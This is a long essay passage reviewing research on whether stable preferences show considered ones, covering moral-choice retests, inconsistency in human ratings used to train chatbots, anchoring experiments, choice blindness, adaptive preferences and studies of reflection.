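Keswani and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Of 1,410 participants, they analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. The sessions lasted about 22 minutes and were about two days apart. Each included 60 choices between patients described by eight features, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. People departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were steadiest when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less steady when the features were evenly split. People were also less steady if their choices seemed to depend on more features, and modestly less steady if they took longer.

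Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are more than random noise, since they correlate with how hard the case was and how the person decided. But part of this correlation may be an artefact. Someone who answers at random will get estimated weights close to zero, so every pair of patients will look like a close call for her. Those small weights will tend to be scattered across all eight features, so she will also seem to take everything into account. Boerstler and colleagues avoided the problem with close calls by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, and still found that close calls were less stable. The link between instability and hard cases is therefore probably real, but the link between instability and the number of features a person considers is less certain.

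### Simpler deciders

The larger study also found that some people's way of deciding became simpler over time. Keswani and colleagues sorted participants by whether their answers to the repeated pairs were stable and whether the models fitted to their sessions were stable. The 147 people who were stable on both counts started with fairly simple patterns of choice, which became simpler as they relied more and more on whichever feature mattered most to them. Another 49 people, whose answers were stable but whose models changed, started with more complicated patterns that became simpler in the same way.

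People may have simplified because of fatigue, since deciding between two patients on eight features is tiring and looking mainly at life expectancy is a quick way to finish. Or they may have been working out what they thought, and found after a few dozen cases that one feature mattered much more to them than the others. Keswani and colleagues can't tell from the choices alone which explanation is right, though the two predict somewhat different patterns. A tired person should recover in two days, so fatigue would make people simplify during a session and then return to their old pattern at the start of the next one. A settled view should carry over to the next session, but so would boredom with the whole study.

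People who completed all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. Those whose choices were most stable tended to list more features than their choices seemed to depend on. They may have considered the other features and found that these rarely changed their choice, or they may have stopped considering them without noticing. If the second explanation is right, some of the most stable answers in the study were among the least considered.

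The remaining participants gave less stable answers. For 55 of them, the models changed little, and these participants seemed to use many features throughout. The other 153 were unstable on both measures. They used the most features of any group but decided faster than the 55. Keswani and colleagues suggest that this group may have treated each case separately or answered partly at random.

This instability matters for AI systems meant to act on people's moral views, because such systems usually learn from a single round of answers. Keswani and colleagues trained several models to predict participants' choices. For one type of neural network, trained separately on each person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers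 together, the gap was 5 points, but this model predicted every group worse than the personal models did.

Some of this error is unavoidable. If a person gives her usual answer 80% of the time, predictions based on even a perfect description of her preferences will be wrong one time in five. But errors also grew as more time passed since training. In the most unstable group, this increase was statistically significant for models trained on three of the four sessions tested, and narrowly missed significance for the fourth. A constant level of randomness would not make predictions worse by the end of the week. So the priorities of some of these people seem to have shifted within days, although the regression estimates put the rise in errors at only a few percentage points.

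### Ratings of AI systems

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on people's judgements of their replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of these judgements are not preferences. Part of their evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers found 44 cases in which one person gave the same reply, from the same model to the same message, ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

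They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as mistakes about the task and 1 as a genuine preference that hadn't settled. In the most striking case, a person wrote "Hello", the chatbot greeted them and offered to help, and the person rated this reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

The 44 cases were chosen because they were inconsistent, so they can't show how common inconsistency is, and the 57% figure can't be extended to ratings or raters in general. Ghafouri and colleagues classified each case partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about its subject. They judged that nobody could about a greeting, and they classified all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes. But they treated someone whose ratings of a reply about insurrection moved from 63 to 85 as having a real but unsettled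 view. Both judgments are reasonable guesses, though the method partly determined the finding about greetings. The paper acknowledges that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce identical ratings.

Some of the swings in scores for the same reply could also be sensible if people used the slider to compare the replies in front of them. According to *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people in the original study rated replies from up to four models at the start of each conversation. A plain greeting might have been the best of four on one occasion and the worst on another.

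It is unclear how common such inconsistencies are in PRISM, and neither figure reported by Ghafouri and colleagues is a safe base rate. In the main text, they report that 20% of 683 comparable pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points. In an appendix, using the same threshold for message similarity, they report 55% of about 44,000 pairs. The larger set may include different replies to similar messages, which people would have good reason to rate differently.

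In PluriHarms, a dataset where 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be, leaving out the more inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. This looks like evidence that people without real preferences were making the data too permissive.

But Ghafouri and colleagues use "inconsistent" in an unusual sense. They grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied across *different* requests within a theme, compared with random groups of that person's ratings. They did not measure whether raters gave the same answer twice. Suppose one rater thinks every request about privacy is very harmful, and another thinks some are dangerous and others are innocent. The second rater will count as more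 inconsistent, and will also give lower harm scores on average, even if she would repeat every rating exactly. Filtering by this measure may remove some careless people, but it will also remove people who distinguish between requests on the same theme. The result shows that the choice of raters matters a good deal, but not that the filtered verdicts are closer to what people think. The paper also leaves open whether filtering would improve a trained model.

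The longest interval in this group of studies also comes from the PRISM participants. In 2023 each wrote two to five sentences about how they wanted AI systems to behave. Kirk and colleagues brought 530 of them back in September 2025, about 22 months after the original study. The share using language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%, yet 92% agreed that their old statement still reflected their preferences.

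However, participants were shown their statement before they answered. Agreeing with a sensible paragraph they had written is much easier than writing it again from scratch, and they could have agreed without having thought about the subject since 2023. Also, only about a third of the original sample came back. When offered the chance to edit their statement, 47% did, so at least 39% of those who returned both endorsed what they had written and changed it. Kirk and colleagues describe the edits as small. They averaged 121 characters, or about one sentence, in statements only a few sentences long.

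In the same study, participants talked to four AI models side by side, then ranked them and separately rated them in the same sitting. The model they ranked first was also the one they rated highest only 69% of the time. It makes little sense to compare this figure with the higher rate at which people agreed with a 22-month-old statement and call one preference more stable, because the two figures measure such different things. Two of the four models were almost equally popular, so many of the mismatches may have come from people who had no strong favourite.

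### Close calls

Converse inferred from unstable answers that many people had no real opinion, and Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar inference about ratings. This inference is weakest when the options are nearly tied. A person can think hard about two patients, conclude that their claims are almost equal, and pick one this week and the other the next. Her view of the patients has not changed, and she would have said "it's very close" both times if she had been able to.

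In the invented figures for the bus survey, considered preferences repeat 90% of the time, and a changed answer lowers the chance that a preference was considered from 50% to 20%. If the question is hard and considered preferences repeat only 76% of the time, as in the contested kidney choices, a changed answer lowers that chance only to about 38%. If the options are exactly tied, considered answers match half the time. People who simply remember what they said are then more consistent than people who think again, and a changed answer raises the chance to 56%.

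Researchers can avoid some of this by letting people say that they are undecided or that the options are equal. These answers may still miss something, because options can be hard to compare without being equal. If the woman in the bus survey thought the bus line and the parks were equally good, a small improvement to the parks, such as a few extra benches, should make her prefer the parks. If she still couldn't decide, the options would seem to be hard to compare rather than equal. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Whether the options were equal or hard to compare, her changing answers wouldn't show that she hadn't thought about them.

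Boerstler and colleagues add that instability in close cases is still a practical problem, even if it is not a sign of carelessness. Who gets the kidney matters to the patients, though the person deciding may be indifferent between them. Leaving out hard cases because people waver would also remove the most informative data about where a person draws the line.

### Learning

People also change their answers because they have learned something. The woman may read that the bus line will miss her neighbourhood, or try a similar bus and find that it makes her ill. Her first answer may have been carefully considered given the evidence she had, but a person who responds to reasons should change her answer when she learns something like this. On a retest, she would appear less stable than someone who kept the same answer whatever she learned.

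The order of the answers can help distinguish learning from wavering. If someone learns something lasting, her answers should change and then stay changed, as in bus, bus, parks, parks. If she is wavering, they should go back and forth. But four answers from one person are weak evidence, since a coin tossed four times will switch sides exactly once 37.5% of the time. Researchers would need to ask many people, or ask each person many more times. They could also ask people why they changed, which Keswani and colleagues recommend after finding that choices alone show little about the cause.

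A change in preference may not be learning even if it lasts and the person can give a reason for it, because people can be persuaded by bad arguments or invent reasons afterwards. A change is legitimate when it responds to something that bears on the choice by the person's own standards. A new fact about the bus route is relevant in this way, but fatigue and the order in which the options appeared are not. This is why it matters so much whether the people who decided more simply were tired or had made up their minds. When a person's preferences differ, which one an AI system should follow also depends on this distinction between relevant and irrelevant influences.

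### Changed circumstances

In other cases the person's situation changes while her values stay the same. A patient may want doctors to try resuscitation while she expects to recover, but not once she is dying. She could have held a single preference all along, to be resuscitated if and only if it is likely to give her more good months. But researchers who survey her only on whether she wants resuscitation will record a change of mind.

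Murali and colleagues list several patterns in the end-of-life studies that look more like responses to events than like noise. In one study, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. In another, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. A third found that changes in patients' broad goals went together with changes in whether they wanted a mechanical heart pump. But the evidence is patchy. Of the two studies that looked at poor well-being, one found it made changes less likely, and the other found it made a switch towards dying in an institution more likely. Auriemma and colleagues had also found no consistent relationship between changes in health and changes in preference in the nine studies that examined it.

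A change of circumstances can both give someone a good reason for a new preference and distort it. Patients who felt hopeless were more likely to shift their goals from living longer to living better. Some may have come to understand their situation more clearly, while others may have had a treatable depression. Murali and colleagues also mention a study that asked terminally ill patients about their will to live every twelve hours and found that it rose and fell with their health and emotional state. A wish that appears on a bad night and is gone by morning is probably a poor basis for an irreversible decision. The patient may still have a view about dying, but asking once is a bad way to find out what it is.

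People tend to assume that they will want later what they want now, which psychologists call projection bias. A healthy person who writes that she would never want to live on a ventilator may repeat this at every retest for ten years without having a good idea of what she would want as a patient. If she changes her mind in hospital, her later preference could be the better informed of the two, despite being less stable.

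### Experiences that change what a person values

Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned in advance and also change what they care about. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul calls these transformative experiences. Her main example is having a first child. Someone who has never been a parent can read about it and talk to parents, but according to Paul she can't know what it will be like for her. If she has the child, she may come to value new things and care much less about things that were once central to her life.

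A considered preference can change when a person's life does. Suppose a woman thinks carefully at 30 and prefers not to have children. She has one at 35, and at 40 she strongly prefers the life she has. A retest would show a complete reversal, but it is hard to call either preference unconsidered, since each was based on reasons and experience that mattered to her at the time. Her preference at 30 might have survived any amount of further thought. Having a child changed it, and on Paul's view thinking could not have substituted for that experience.

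The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), is more optimistic about making such choices rationally. In his view, a person can estimate what she would come to value, partly from what happened to people like her, and give some weight to the values of her past, present and future selves. Sensible people could disagree about how much weight each should get. Paul worries that relying on statistics about other people leaves out one's own point of view in the decisions where it seems to matter most. She suggests that people can instead choose based on whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and who they would become.

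Neither approach makes the later preference automatically better. Paul imagines that people can choose to become vampires, and that everyone who has done so loves it and says they would never go back. Their approval isn't very reassuring, because becoming a vampire might be what causes it. Even if every vampire gave the same answer each time they were asked over several centuries, a human trying to decide still wouldn't know how much to trust it.

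## Can a preference be stable without being considered?

Paul's vampires give the same answer every time because of something that happened to them, whether or not they ever thought about it. Psychologists have produced milder versions of this in the laboratory by pushing people towards a preference by means unrelated to its merits, then checking whether it lasts. These experiments are evidence about the denominator of the likelihood ratio, the probability that a preference will be stable if the person has not considered it.

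### Prices that start from a random number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students at MIT six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, said whether they would buy each product for that much, and then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so the students had a reason to answer honestly. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

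The prices were still orderly. More than 95% of students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for an ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this *coherent arbitrariness*, because a person's valuations make sense relative to one another although their overall level is arbitrary.

Ariely and colleagues explain this by saying that people have only a range of acceptable prices in mind. Suppose a student would consider paying anything from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine, and her number gives a price of $25. She could reasonably accept or refuse. If she accepts, for whatever reason, her answer becomes a precedent, and she now has to value the ordinary wine at $25 or more and the better wine at more than that. They say that the first decision "imprints" a valuation, and that people then make their later decisions consistent with it.

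Students may have been trying to guess the wine's shop price, so the researchers then tested something with no market, a high-pitched scream played through headphones. In one experiment, 132 people heard 30 seconds of it. Some then said whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for sounds of different lengths, nine times in all. People who started with 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, and those who started with 10 cents asked for 40. Both groups wanted more money for longer sounds, in about the same proportions. The gap between the groups did not shrink detectably over the nine rounds, although people kept hearing the sound they were pricing.

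Another experiment tested whether the first number matters more than later ones. Forty-four people heard three different sounds, each preceded by a question about a different payment. Half were asked about 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and half about the same amounts in reverse order. For the third sound, the people who had started at 10 cents and had just been asked about 90 wanted 45 cents, while those who had started at 90 and had just been asked about 10 wanted 63. The first number still had more influence than the last.

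Ariely and colleagues also had people bid against one another in small groups for the chance to be paid to listen to sounds. Bids converged within each group, but at different levels across groups. The average payment per sound was 8 cents in groups that had started with 10 cents, and 59 cents in groups that had started with a dollar. So when several people come to agree on a value, it may be because they all started from the same number.

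The starting number made no detectable difference when people ranked the sound against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or spilling an ice cream, or when they chose between the sound and having a finger squeezed in a vise. They may have had a sensible view of how unpleasant the noise was but no idea what that was worth in cents. The effect also appeared without money. In the last experiment, people traded the noise against a drink of Gatorade mixed with vinegar. Those asked early on about three minutes of noise, rather than one, would put up with the noise for roughly twice as long to avoid the drink. The arbitrary part seems to be the rate at which people exchange one thing for another.

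All of this shows consistency within a single session, not stability over time. Yoon and Fong (2019) studied the longer term in *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments*. In their first main study, 150 students considered six products at a random price between $0 and $99 and then said how much they would pay. Each extra dollar in the random price raised their offers by about 24 cents. When they priced the products again four or eight weeks later, each extra dollar in the original random price still raised their offers by about 12 cents. At that rate, someone who had drawn $90 would offer nearly $10 more than someone who had drawn $10, for products that cost $48 on average.

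Most of the students could no longer recall the number they had drawn, and those who could were not noticeably more affected by it. In a second study, half the participants at first only said yes or no to the random price, then stated a valuation a week later. The number influenced them about as much as it did participants who had also stated a valuation at the start, so people weren't simply repeating an earlier valuation.

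### Do the anchoring results hold up?

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the first experiment with the scream on 116 students in Bologna. People who started with 50 cents asked for 29% more than those who started with 10 cents, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the original, they asked for 50% more. Ariely and colleagues had capped very high answers at 101 cents, and without that cap the difference in Bologna disappeared. Maniadis and colleagues could not make a full comparison because the original data had been lost.

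Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that this was not a failure to replicate. Nearly half of the valuations in Bologna were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low starting number to push them down, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fairly large effect. Simonsohn also repeats the social security experiment with his students every year, and he found the effect in 2013, when he used a ticket to see Jerry Seinfeld.

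Because of mixed results like these, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) pooled earlier data and ran new replications in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*. In their experiments, people who saw high numbers gave valuations about 30% higher than people who saw low ones did. Among the MIT students, the difference was 71%.

*On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020) poses the most serious challenge. In its experiment, 316 students in Amsterdam rolled a ten-sided die twice to set a price for a bottle of wine, so that the number was obviously random. Students who rolled high asked for €6.07 to give up the wine, and those who rolled low asked for €5.79, a difference that could easily be chance. Ioannidis and colleagues then compared 19 studies with real payments, including their own, and found effects only where participants could have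 taken the number as a hint about the price. They put Yoon and Fong's experiments in this group because the instructions did not rule out a connection between the random price and the true one. The other group, with obviously random numbers, contained only one earlier paper and their own experiment.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes across all kinds of numerical judgement, reports similar results. The average effect is large, but it is smaller or absent when the anchor is random or when people have an incentive to be accurate.

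So the original experiments probably overstate how easily a meaningless number can set a valuation. This weakens the point about stability less. A student who mistakes a random number for a hint, and is still offering too much two months later, has a lasting valuation based on an error. She would presumably revise it if someone told her where the number came from, so it isn't considered. Outside the laboratory, the first number usually does look informative, whether it comes from a shop, an estate agent or a chatbot.

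### Preferences learned in one set of options

People can also become consistent by learning how to handle one particular choice. Suppose a man regularly orders lunch from a menu with a cheap sandwich, a good but expensive salad, and a worse salad at the same high price. The two salads are easy to compare, so he gets into the habit of ordering the good one, and after a month he does so without hesitation. He may have learned that he values good food more than money, in which case he should keep ordering the good salad even if the café stops selling the worse one. But if he has learned only that the good salad is better than the worse one, he will then have no settled way to choose between the salad and the sandwich.

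Amir and Levav (2008), in *Choice construction versus preference construction*, argue that people often learn a way of choosing rather than a preference. In their experiments, people who chose repeatedly from sets of the same type became consistent, but what they had learned did not carry over reliably to sets of a different type.

However, *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* found that the effect of a decoy did carry over into a later choice. The paper describes the wider evidence as mixed, with reports of constructed preferences that last for years and others that fade within minutes. The two results may be compatible if people sometimes learn a rule about the options ("take the one that clearly beats another") and sometimes learn how much weight to give to price or quality. The rule is useless once the decoy has gone, but the weights still apply. The man's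 preference is therefore stable only while the menu stays the same if he has learned the rule, but more generally stable if he has learned the weights, even though the salad he didn't want influenced them.

### Liking something because one chose it

After people choose between two things they like about equally, they tend to rate the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. The psychologist Jack Brehm reported this in 1956, using household objects. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, choosing is uncomfortable because the rejected option had attractions and the chosen one has faults, and people reduce the discomfort by changing how they see the options. If so, choosing could make a preference stable without any further thought about the options' merits.

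In the standard experiment, people rate some items, choose between pairs of them, and rate them all again. In *How choice affects and reflects preferences* (2010), Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that this procedure will appear to change preferences even when they stay the same. Suppose a woman's real liking is 4.3 for Lisbon and 3.7 for Athens on a six-point scale, but her ratings are a little noisy and she first gives both a 4. Because the ratings are equal, the experimenter asks her to choose between the two. She picks Lisbon 80% of the time. When she rates the cities again, her ratings average 4.3 for Lisbon and 3.7 for Athens.

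If she picked Lisbon, the chosen city has gained 0.3 and the rejected one has lost 0.3, so the gap between them has grown by 0.6. If she picked Athens, it has moved by 0.6 the other way. On average the apparent effect of choosing is

0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36

Her liking for the cities never changed. Her choice showed a small difference in liking that appeared in her second ratings but not in her first.

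Chen and Risen suggested a control in which people rate the items twice and then choose. This choice can't have influenced either set of ratings. Yet if the experimenter uses it to sort the cities into chosen and rejected, the same gap of 0.36 will appear. Only an effect larger than the one in the control group is evidence that choosing changes preferences.

Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012), in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, used a version of this control. Their 39 students rated 80 holiday destinations. Nineteen then chose one destination from each pair they were shown, while a computer picked at random for the other 20. In most pairs, the student had rated the two destinations equally. Everyone rated the destinations again a few minutes later, and 18 people, nine from each group, rated them once more after two and a half to three years.

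The students who had made their own choices raised their ratings of the destinations they had picked from equally rated pairs, straight afterwards and years later. Their ratings of the rejected destinations did not change significantly. The computer's picks had no effect on anyone's ratings. About six months after the last ratings, the control group made their own choices. When the researchers sorted the control group's earlier ratings by these choices, the chosen destinations had also gained in the immediate ratings, but by less than in the other group. The usual effect was therefore partly an artefact, though part of it seems to have been real.

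The control group chose about three years after their first ratings, by which time some of their tastes had probably changed, while the others had chosen on the same day. The comparison may therefore underestimate the artefact in the immediate ratings. For the later ratings, the comparison is if anything too strict, because the control group chose only a few months after giving those ratings. More seriously, the claim about persistence depends on nine people who chose for themselves. Sharot and colleagues detected no fading, but with so few people they could have missed a good deal of it. They also acknowledge that people may have been influenced by memories of the rating they gave a destination just after choosing.

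Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, had dealt with the artefact differently. Participants believed they were choosing between two destinations whose names flashed up too briefly to read, but the screen actually showed meaningless characters. They were then told which destination they had "chosen", and afterwards rated it higher. A blind choice can't reveal what someone already preferred, so Chen and Risen's argument doesn't apply.

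It also rules out the explanation that ratings rise because comparing the options helps people learn what they care about. In an ordinary choice, comparing Lisbon with Athens might help the woman realize that she cares a lot about being near the Atlantic. Her rating of Lisbon would then rise because she had thought about it, a small case of consolidation. The participants in the blind experiment had nothing to compare, and their ratings still went up.

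These holidays were hypothetical. An earlier study by Victor Vroom and Edward Deci followed business school graduates into their jobs, and suggests that experience reduces some of the extra liking for the chosen option. The graduates continued to look down on the jobs they had rejected, perhaps because they never got to try them. Stability is therefore especially weak evidence for a preference about an option the person never tried, since she has had no chance to find out that she was wrong.

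### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) open *Preference change through choice* with an Eddie Izzard sketch in which the Inquisition offers heretics "Cake or Death?", which they present as one of the few choices where people can be relied on to have stable preferences. Johansson and Hall had already shown how easily people lose track of choices between more evenly matched options. In an experiment published in 2005, people pointed to the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used a card trick to hand them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. Most people didn't notice the switch. They explained the choice they had not made, sometimes by mentioning features found only in the face they had rejected. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

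In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between the same faces again. Those who had missed a swap were more likely to pick the face they had originally rejected. This result also avoids Chen and Risen's artefact, because noise in the first ratings would make people more likely to choose the face they really liked better, and these people became less likely to choose it.

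Preferences between strangers' faces matter little to most people, but something similar happens with politics. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked people their opinions on current issues and secretly reversed some of the answers. They asked one group to confirm the answers and another to also give arguments for them. Participants corrected only about half of the reversed answers. A week later, their attitudes were still closer to the reversed answers than at first. The shift was considerably larger among people who had given arguments. A second experiment, with 232 people, produced the same pattern.

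This result is difficult for the view that being able to give reasons is the mark of a considered preference. The people who had the most to say for their new position also shifted furthest towards it, even though they held it only because an experimenter had moved a mark on a form. Asking them for reasons seems to have helped make the preference stable.

These people may have considered the question belatedly, but the experimenter determined which side they argued for. Someone who has always opposed a tax may, while explaining why it is a good idea, come across an argument she had never taken seriously. If the form had shown her original answer, though, she would presumably have found arguments for that and become more confident in it. Her reasons can't have settled the matter if she would have found equally satisfying ones on either side.

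The effect has limits. People caught half of the alterations, so they had some knowledge of their own views, and a week is a short time. In the second experiment, people with stronger analytical skills corrected more of the alterations, while people more involved in politics did not.

### Wanting what is available

Circumstances can do slowly what these experimenters did in a few minutes. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster took his title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He called this adaptive preference formation, and asked why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if the wants have themselves shrunk to fit what people can get. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum made related arguments about poverty and the position of women. Applied to stability, the argument runs roughly as follows:

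1. People tend to stop wanting things that they believe they can't have.
2. This often happens without their noticing, and without their weighing the things they have given up.
3. While the constraint remains, so does whatever keeps the preference in place.
4. A preference formed in this way will therefore be stable whether or not the person's own reasons support it.
5. So its stability is little or no evidence that the person has considered it.

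In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen supports something like the first premise with a survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of the widows, although widows were a badly deprived group. These are reports of health, not preferences. Sen's point is that people who have been deprived for long enough may stop seeing their deprivation as something to complain about.

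The second premise is harder to establish, because people can also lower their hopes deliberately. Elster distinguished the fox from someone who practises what he called character planning, training herself to want less because she knows she can't have more. The two might give identical answers on every survey. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes malnourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh who had no clean water and did not regard this as unfair or unusual until a government programme showed them what other people had. Their acceptance seems to have depended on not knowing the alternatives. In many other cases, an observer has no such evidence and has to guess.

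The third premise suggests testing a preference by removing the constraint. Suppose the woman in the bus survey, who sold her car, got a free one and promptly stopped caring about the bus line. Her steady support for it then probably depended largely on not having a car. But she might have held one sensible preference throughout, which was to take the bus only when she couldn't drive. If she still preferred the bus after getting the car, the reason might be habit. And a survey can't remove constraints such as caste or a lifelong disability.

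Critics have mostly objected to how people use the conclusion. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that an adapted preference can be entirely reasonable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, a keen runner who loses the use of her legs might gradually come to care more about chess. She would not have done so if she could still run, but it would be strange to tell her that the new preference isn't really hers, or that she would be better off still longing to run marathons. Everyone chooses a career and a partner from limited options, and most people come to prefer what they have, so if this were enough to discredit a preference, few preferences would be credible.

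Other critics think the label is disrespectful. In *Minds of Their Own* (2002), Uma Narayan discusses women in a religious community in Old Delhi who live in seclusion and wear the veil. She shows that these women could describe clearly what they lost by wearing it and what they gained, including standing in their community, though outsiders might assume they had been duped. They were bargaining under bad conditions, which takes a fair amount of thought. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), Elizabeth Barnes raises a similar worry that non-disabled people too readily discount what disabled people say about their own lives. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), tries to keep the concept while avoiding the insult. She thinks outsiders can have grounds to question preferences that are bad for people's basic flourishing, but should do so by deliberating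 with the people concerned, without assuming they can't think for themselves.

These replies are convincing against anyone who infers that a person never thought about a preference from the fact that it fits her constraints. They barely affect the argument above, which concludes only that stability can't settle whether a preference was considered. The secluded women in Delhi had considered their situation, as shown by what they said about its costs and benefits. Their years of wearing the veil don't show this, because they would have kept wearing it even if they had never thought about it.

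### Origin and persistence

Where a preference came from and why it has lasted are separate facts, and neither can be inferred from the other. A valuation can start from a random number and last because people like to be consistent, and a political opinion can start from a forged answer and last because the person who now holds it is good at arguing. We can know this in the experiments because chance or the experimenter decided where each person started. If two groups begin with the same reasons, on average, and still differ weeks later, the difference must come from the starting point. Outside a laboratory, nobody can make this comparison for a single person, because she has only one history.

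A preference that began arbitrarily can also become well considered. A student who first valued a wine because of her social security number can later drink it, compare it with others and conclude that it is worth the price. Yet her answers on the two dates might be exactly the same as if she had never opened the bottle.

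## Does reflection without AI make preferences last?

If someone can start from an arbitrary number and later come to hold a price for good reasons, thinking should help her do so, and we might expect her preference to last longer afterwards. In studies without AI, researchers have given people practice at choosing, a night to think, a chance to correct contradictions, or a weekend of discussion. People usually changed their answers and often made them more consistent with one another, but there is much less evidence that the new answers last.

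### Practice and consistency

Hoeffler and Ariely's *Constructing Stable Preferences* used unpleasant electronic noises because the researchers wanted a subject on which nobody had any experience. Each noise had a loudness, a length and a number of points that counted towards participants' pay. The 84 students began in one of four groups. One group only read descriptions of noises, and another also heard them. A third made easy choices between noises that differed only in points, and a fourth made hard choices that involved trade-offs. Everyone then made 45 choices among ten new noises, listening to each one they picked, and finally divided 100 points among the ten to show how much they liked each.

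Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often a student's choices went against her final scores. They conclude that hard choices had made preferences more stable, but the total number of these conflicts did not differ significantly between students who had started with hard choices and those who had started with easy ones. The students who had started with easy choices were more confident in their later answers, although their answers were no more consistent. Easy questions can apparently make people feel that they know what they want.

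Conflicts with the final scores became rarer over the 45 choices in most groups, falling from 35% to 21% among students who had read about the noises and heard them. This is weak evidence that preferences settled, because conflicts would also have become rarer if tastes had drifted at random throughout the session. Late choices were made closer in time to the final scores, so tastes would have had less time to change.

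The same problem affects another of the studies, in which 39 students made 12 choices among microwave ovens and then rated the ovens. The share of choices that conflicted with the students' own ratings fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second. Each choice was among three ovens, so random choices would have conflicted with the ratings about two-thirds of the time, and even after practice the students were not very far from that rate.

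In the remaining study, 182 students either chose between two products or only read about them, then estimated how important each attribute was to the average student and how far off that estimate might be. Those who had chosen gave slightly narrower ranges. But the ranges measure confidence in those estimates, not whether the students' own preferences last.

The three studies offer some evidence that practice makes preferences steadier within a session, but none that it makes them better. A student could become very steady just by looking at the pay and ignoring everything else. Testing whether preferences improved would require another standard, such as whether the students who had faced hard choices were happier with the noises they picked. Experience can also change a preference before it settles. Hoeffler and Ariely note that people often start with sweet wines and light beers and move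 on to drier and more bitter ones, so someone retested partway through would still be learning what she liked.

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, presenting the same underlying choices in several formats. For instance, one format showed a gamble in two stages, and another combined the stages into a single set of odds. When a student's answers conflicted, the researchers showed her both and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. She could then change one answer, both or neither. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students repeated the whole procedure.

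Among those 237 students, inconsistencies between formats fell from 22.4% of the possible number at the start of the first session to 8.4% at the end of the second. Circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. When asked to reconsider pairs of answers, the students changed conflicting pairs 46% of the time but pairs that already agreed only 1.9% of the time, so they weren't changing answers just because someone had asked. They may still have wanted to look consistent to the experimenters. One piece of evidence against this is that students were as likely at the end as at the start, about 14%, to choose differently depending on whether they had first turned down a safe investment.

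Stability between the sessions improved much less. The students' first choices in the two sessions matched 68.1% of the time, and their final choices, after reconsidering, matched 72.2%. Most students saw different sums of money in the second session, which could justify a different answer. But even among those who saw the same sums, agreement rose only from 72.5% to 77.7%. Evidently, a student could make her answers consistent with each other in one session and still settle on a different set of consistent answers three weeks later.

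Students said they had revised because they had made a mistake in 46% of cases, and because answering the questions had changed what they wanted in 38%. Benjamin and colleagues take both reasons as signs that the students accepted the principle behind the correction. This is reasonable, but the second reason sounds at least as much like constructing a preference as discovering one.

### A night to think

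Economists often ask people what they would pay for something that isn't on sale yet, and usually expect an answer in the same interview. In surveys about new cholera and typhoid vaccines in India, Bangladesh, Mozambique and Vietnam between 2002 and 2006, researchers gave some people a night to think first. Cook, Jeuland and colleagues (2012) combined the results in *Giving Stated Preference Respondents "Time to Think"*. On average, people who had the extra night were willing to pay about 40% less for a vaccine for themselves than those who didn't. Without one extreme figure from Vietnam, the average would be 36%, and some of the differences included in it could be due to chance. Half of those with extra time spent 20 minutes or less thinking, and 69% talked to their spouse.

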